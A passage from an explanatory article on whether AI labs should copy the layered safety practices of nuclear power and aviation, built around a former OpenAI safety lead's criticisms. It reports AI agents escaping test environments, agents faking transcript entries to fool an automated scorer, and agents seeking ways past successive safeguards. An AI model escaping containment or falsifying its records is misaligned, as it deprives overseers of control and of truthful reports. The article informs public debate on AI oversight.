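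Unlike US nuclear plants, labs also have few outside standards to meet. In September 2026 the leading American AI companies promised the White House that they would regulate themselves, with internal controls and help from outside experts. Without binding rules, labs lack one of the pressures that keep safety work from shrinking. Researchers also lose the best opportunity to measure the effect of staffing, because a legal minimum that applied to only some labs would create a natural experiment, as Queensland's nursing law did.

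### The case for copying nuclear power and aviation

Robinson thinks labs should learn from these industries anyway. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dealing with catastrophic risks. He criticizes OpenAI for releasing a system, then looking for problems and improving its safeguards. In an Atlantic essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argues that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable.

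David Robinson accepts that trial and error suited chatbots, but he said in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that agents that act in the world need more layers of protection. He gave the example of an airline mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Passengers survive because other safeguards catch the mistake. He wants governments to expect the same redundancy for AI.

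Anthropic's own account supports him on this point. The company found that its hacking tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when they needed several. Engineers know how to add such layers, and more engineers could add them sooner.

However, Robinson's argument is more about time than headcount. He describes his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, and blames the sprint from one launch to the next. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his call for "careful, time-consuming planning". A lab that hired 100 people and kept the same launch dates would have more staff for second checks, but not the slower pace he thinks those checks need.

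OpenAI replied that it keeps tightening its procedures and doesn't hesitate to pause training or delay a launch when necessary. It had paused training twice in three months by the end of September. But both pauses came after agents had escaped, so they are also examples of the habit Robinson objects to.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, takes a different view of the risk, though he was responding to Amodei's proposal to slow down development, not to Robinson. He called the proposal a "distraction" and said that if experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He also pointed out that companies may face lawsuits and criminal charges for what their agents do. The threat of liability gives companies a reason to pay for safety staff, but that reason is weaker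 for the worst accidents because a company can't lose more than it owns.

A better reason to doubt that the older industries' methods will transfer is that aviation and nuclear power became safe partly by studying disasters, which is a form of the trial and error that Robinson wants labs to give up. Labs can copy the resulting practices, such as independent checks and the authority to stop work, but not the decades of records from which engineers know how a valve or a turbine blade fails. Robinson believes that people in other industries already know how to run AI companies safely, but their experience is with machines whose failures they understand.

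An AI agent may also look for a way past the next safeguard, which a tired mechanic doesn't do. The agents in OpenAI's tests researched how to fake their transcripts because they thought an automated scorer would read them. METR estimates that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it studied contained fake entries, though all the fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot. A second safeguard can make a system far more reliable against random mistakes, but it may add much less against an agent that is trying to defeat both safeguards.

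Robinson acknowledges that containment has limits. In the radio interview, he asked what would happen if models became better at escaping test environments than people are at keeping them in. He said the only protection left would be a model that wants to do the right thing when nobody is watching.
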